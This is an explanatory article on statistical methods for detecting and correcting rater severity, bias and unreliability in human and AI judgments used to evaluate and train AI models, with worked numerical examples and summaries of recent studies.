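The simplest assumption is that a rater is too harsh or too lenient by the same amount on every answer. The many-facet Rasch model, which helped researchers separate examiners' severity from pupils' ability, can also separate raters' severity from the quality of AI outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) replaces the pupil's ability with the output's quality, and the task with the criterion being scored, such as accuracy. The rater's severity and the heights of the steps between neighboring scores work as before.

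Suppose the steps on a five-point scale have heights of −3, −1, 1 and 3 logits, and the criterion's difficulty is 0. If a rater of average severity gives an answer a 3, the best estimate of its quality from that score is 0 logits. If the rater is 1 logit more severe than average, the estimate is 1 logit, and an average rater would give an answer of that quality about 3.5. The correction therefore adds about half a point in the middle of the scale. It adds less near the top, where scores have little room to rise. An answer that the severe rater would score 4.4 on average would get about 4.7 from an average rater.

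Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let the step heights differ between raters, so the model can capture a rater's tendency to bunch scores towards the middle, which a single severity number can't.

The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same items. If Ana and Ben both score one answer, and Ben and Carla both score another, the model can compare Ana with Carla through Ben. The Malaysian teachers in the speaking-test study each heard only six of the 30 pupils, but Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore gave them overlapping assignments. If juniors and seniors never score the same answer, the model can't compare the two groups' severity.

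Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 raters' scores for news summaries that OpenAI had collected. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models. After the correction, two AI models trained with human feedback moved above all the other sources, including the human-written summaries. Severity alone may not explain the change, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a consistently harsh rater would have lowered every source about equally. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each source, often with few ratings, and describe the result as a proof of concept.

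### An error that correlations miss

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of AI essay judges, shows how easily a severe rater can go unnoticed. In it, 12 AI models scored the same 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows four of the models. Typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the last column is calculated by subtracting the squared bias.

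| AI judge | Average gap from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, but all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 189 points from every essay's score doesn't change the correlation. A data vendor that checks raters by correlating their scores with a colleague's would therefore miss even extreme severity.

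The harshest judge had the largest typical error before correction and the smallest after it, so a vendor that dismissed raters for being harsh could be losing its most useful ones.

Human raters may differ less than AI judges do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

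Subtracting one number from every score works only if severity is constant, and here it may not have been. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the human scorers overrated. Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on the English essays, sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. The pattern persisted in two sets of essays, disappeared in a third and reversed in a fourth.

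### A confusion matrix for each rater

Flags need more than one number per rater, because a rater can over-flag harmless answers, miss harmful ones, or both. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which is a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category. These are invented rates for two juniors and a senior:

| Rater | Flags harmful answers | Flags harmless answers |
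|---|---|---|
| Each junior | 90% | 60% |
| Senior | 90% | 5% |

Both juniors flag an answer as harmful and the senior calls it safe. If half of all answers are harmful, the probabilities of an answer being in each category and receiving those three votes are

harmful: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405

harmless: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.171

The chance that this answer is harmful is 0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.171), or about 19%, although a majority vote would have flagged it. Each junior's flag multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.5, because juniors flag so many harmless answers, while the senior's "safe" rating divides the odds by 9.5.

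Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the method starts from a guess, often based on majority votes, and alternates between two steps. It first calculates each answer's chance of being harmful, as above. It then re-estimates each rater's rates, counting the example answer as 0.19 harmful and 0.81 harmless. If the answers a junior rated add up to 60 harmless ones, and the answers the junior flagged account for 33 of those, the junior's false-alarm rate becomes 55%. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters make different kinds of errors.

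This corrects for a rater whose threshold for flagging answers is too low or too high. It doesn't correct for a junior rater who flags harmless answers mainly when they mention bleach, because the matrix has only one error rate for all harmless answers.

The method also treats all harmful answers as equally hard to recognize. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, tested it on five dentists' readings of thousands of X-rays and on crowd workers' judgments of sentence pairs. It failed to reproduce the pattern of votes, but a version that allowed for each item's difficulty succeeded. They add that facts about raters, such as whether they are students or faculty, can help a model estimate their abilities. A developer could similarly assume that a new junior has the typical junior's rates, then update them as evidence comes in.

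### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

In comparisons, a rater's constant severity has already canceled out, but some raters may still be more reliable than others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method called TriTrust-PBRL that learns a trust value for each rater along with the reward:

P(rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(trust × [r(A) − r(B)])

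If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with a trust of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. A rater with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 chooses A only 27% of the time. With negative trust, the reward model learns from the opposite of a rater's choices instead of ignoring them.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on every possible mix of ten simulated raters, each of whom was reliable, random or adversarial (tending to prefer the worse option). When reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the reward pointed in the right direction in about 99% of runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it pointed in the wrong direction in all 200 runs.

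The method can fail this way because the formula depends only on trust multiplied by the reward gap. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. Hosseini and colleagues choose between them by starting with equal trust in everyone and no difference in reward, which lets the majority determine the first step. When they started with large random differences in reward instead, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to about 57%.

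The method could go wrong on the baby's cough example, where the log odds of choosing the dangerous honey answer were +1.10 for the juniors and −3.89 for the nurses. A trust of 1 for nurses and −0.28 for juniors, with a reward gap of −3.89, reproduces both figures. Reversing all three signs fits equally well but gives the honey answer the higher reward. The pooled votes narrowly favored honey, so if all the data were like this, the method would probably choose the reversed version and give honey a far larger advantage than the +0.03 it gets from ordinary training. In practice, the nurses and juniors would agree on many other comparisons, which should keep the nurses' trust positive.

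A single trust value can't describe a rater's bias towards one feature, even if its sign is right. Suppose a junior rater judges well but adds 0.4 to the log odds of choosing any reassuring answer. When neither answer is reassuring, the junior's choices fit a trust of 1. When a reassuring answer is 0.3 worse than a cautious one, the junior's log odds of choosing it are +0.1 instead of −0.3, which would require a trust of about −0.33. A method that fits one value to both kinds of comparison may discount the junior's good judgments and still learn some of the bias.

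### What the ratings leave open

Severity models have a similar ambiguity. Adding 1 logit to every answer's quality and to every rater's severity doesn't change any prediction, so the model estimates only how severe raters are relative to each other. In Sunkavalli's audit, 11 of the 12 AI judges were severe compared with the human scores, but six were severe and six lenient compared with the judges' own average. The 219-point spread among the judges is the same with either baseline.

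Confusion matrices are ambiguous too. *BayesPath* (2026), a study of AI systems that read tissue slides, points out that votes alone can't determine which estimated category corresponds to which real one. The votes fit just as well if "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped and every good rater is treated as consistently wrong. Han and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every rater does better than guessing.

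With that assumption, Dawid and Skene's method can seem to find out which group over-flags without any known answers. Three raters' yes-or-no votes form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two rates for each rater and the share of harmful answers. (Two raters supply only three numbers for five unknowns.)

But this works only if raters make mistakes independently. Suppose five juniors flag every answer that mentions bleach, while two seniors flag only the dangerous ones. The hidden category that best explains the seven votes is "mentions bleach". The method would score the juniors as nearly perfect and the seniors as careless, and more ratings from the same seven people would only make that result look more certain.

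Without a reference standard, deciding which group is wrong therefore requires an assumption, such as that mistakes are independent, that most raters are reliable, or that senior raters are right. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing AI on video and sound, made the last assumption by treating its in-house experts in the calculation as though they already had a long record of correct labels. That may be reasonable for identifying sounds in a video, but a study of how experts err would be assuming the answer to its own question.

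### Items with known answers

Anchors are items with trusted answers, used to measure a rater's error. Sunkavalli measured each AI judge's average error on a small set of essays with human scores, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. Ten anchor essays reduced the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 167, and 100 reduced it to 160. More anchors added little because the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which a constant correction can't remove.

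Before correction, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Correcting it with 100 anchors reduced that to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The judge's errors were no longer overwhelmingly in one direction, but it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

Anchors can also reveal biases that vary with the item. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 70 social media comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from those ratings, then measured how severely nine AI models rated the comments. They also estimated adjustments for each model on each survey question and, with a larger set of comments, for each group that a comment targeted. A developer could use similar adjustments to check whether a junior rater scores reassuring answers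 too generously, as long as the anchors include both reassuring and cautious answers. The anchor values would still come from a consensus of human raters, which could itself be biased.

### Tracing a bias to particular labels

A developer may have a biased reward model and not know which judgments caused it. Influence functions estimate how the reward model's performance on a trusted set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

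influence = −(gradient of trusted-set loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's loss)

The gradients measure how each loss changes with the reward model's parameters, and H⁻¹ converts a small change in the comparison's weight into a change in those parameters. If the influence is positive, giving the comparison more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's public data and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. Influence functions scored 0.8 at identifying the changed labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.711 in a similar test with 4.17% of the labels changed to favor sycophantic answers. A trusted set of only 50 comparisons was enough to detect the bias.

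The method also found suspicious labels in the original data. Reviewers considered 47 of the 100 comparisons it ranked as most harmful to performance mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random 100.

But the trusted set determines what counts as a bias. Min and colleagues looked for a preference for length using a set in which the better answer was always concise. A reward model that correctly favored a long, thorough answer could look biased by that standard. The trusted set also has to resemble the training data, since using comparisons from another dataset reduced the score to 0.62.

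Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, who labels a few comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels thousands. Both base their choices on the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob gives them the wrong weights. The method identified which of Bob's labels hurt performance on Alice's comparisons, and used this to move his weights closer to hers and raise their agreement by 15.8%. This is a simple form of inexperience, because Bob never misjudges whether an answer is correct. Adjusting the weights would not give a real novice the knowledge needed to notice a wrong dose.

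### Using a small trusted sample to correct a large one

Senior raters might have time to judge only a small fraction of the answers. Suppose juniors score the danger of 5,000 answers and give them an average of 42 out of 100. A trusted panel of seniors also scores a random 100 of these. On that sample, the juniors average 40 and the panel averages 31, so the juniors' estimated bias is +9. The corrected average for all the answers is therefore 42 − 9 = 33.

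Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to each step of a model's training. They calculate the parameter changes that the trusted labels and the cheap labels would each produce on the same small sample, and use the difference to correct what the model learns from the large one. A number *a* sets the strength of the correction:

remaining bias = (1 − a) × bias of the cheap labels

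Setting *a* to 1 removes the whole bias on average but adds noise, because the estimate comes from a small sample. When there are very many cheap labels, the best compromise is

a = bias² / (bias² + variance added by the small sample)

The method is designed to remove most of a large bias but leave most of a small one. Suppose the small sample adds a variance of 9. If the bias is 9 points, *a* is 81/90, or 0.9, and 0.9 points of bias remain. If the bias is 2 points, *a* is only 4/13, and about 1.4 points remain.

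This method can correct a bias towards a feature as well as a constant error, because it compares how the two sets of labels would change the whole model. Frankel and colleagues tested it on Skywork comparisons, keeping the original preferences for 5% of them as the trusted labels. A small AI reward model labelled the rest and agreed with the original preferences 74% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly about style, such as length and formatting. The final reward model's accuracy was 78% with the correction, 68% when the researchers combined the labels without correcting them, and 66% with the trusted labels alone.

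Something other than the correction may have contributed to the gains. Labels that agreed with the trusted preferences only 50% of the time still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, although such labels should contain almost no information about which answer is better. The cheap labels also came from AI models, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with junior and senior raters.

In that case, the trusted sample must be random. If seniors judge only hard answers, their judgments show how juniors err only on hard answers. The trusted judgments must also be accurate. If seniors rate 3 points too low and juniors 9 points too high, a full correction would change the juniors' bias from +9 to −3.

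### What to record and what to duplicate

A developer should store a code for the rater with every judgment, and record the rater's domain knowledge, practice at rating, seniority and guideline training as separate entries. These should describe the rater on the day of the judgment, since a junior hired in January may be an experienced rater by June. It also helps to record the time, the position in the shift, the version of the guidelines, and whether the rater saw anyone else's judgment. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common rating models assume severity doesn't depend on the order in which raters see items, and a developer can check that assumption only if the order was recorded.

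The developer should also keep the original judgment, because a severity model can't recover the scores once a 4 and a 2 have been reduced to "A beat B". If a filter chose the rater, the developer should record the reason for that choice too.

Most answers can still go to one rater, but a few kinds are worth duplicating:

| Items to duplicate | Who should rate them | What they help to reveal |
|---|---|---|
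| A random sample of ordinary answers | At least two juniors and two seniors | How the groups differ in everyday work |
| Versions of an answer that differ only in tone, length or another feature | Juniors and seniors | Whether either group leans towards the feature |
| Answers with known faults, and answers known to be sound | Juniors and seniors, without being told | Which group is wrong, and in which direction |
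| Answers that a rater has judged before | The same rater, on another day | Whether an error is a lasting habit |

The developer needs more duplicates to detect smaller errors. Suppose a rater's errors on known answers vary by about 1 point on a five-point scale. About 30 such answers would usually reveal an average error of half a point, but detecting a quarter of a point would take about 125. The check also needs to be repeated, because raters change. The average scores of Sunkavalli's AI judges shifted by up to 133 points between versions, and rescoring the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Human raters also change as they gain practice or receive revised guidelines, so a correction may be wrong a few months after it was estimated.
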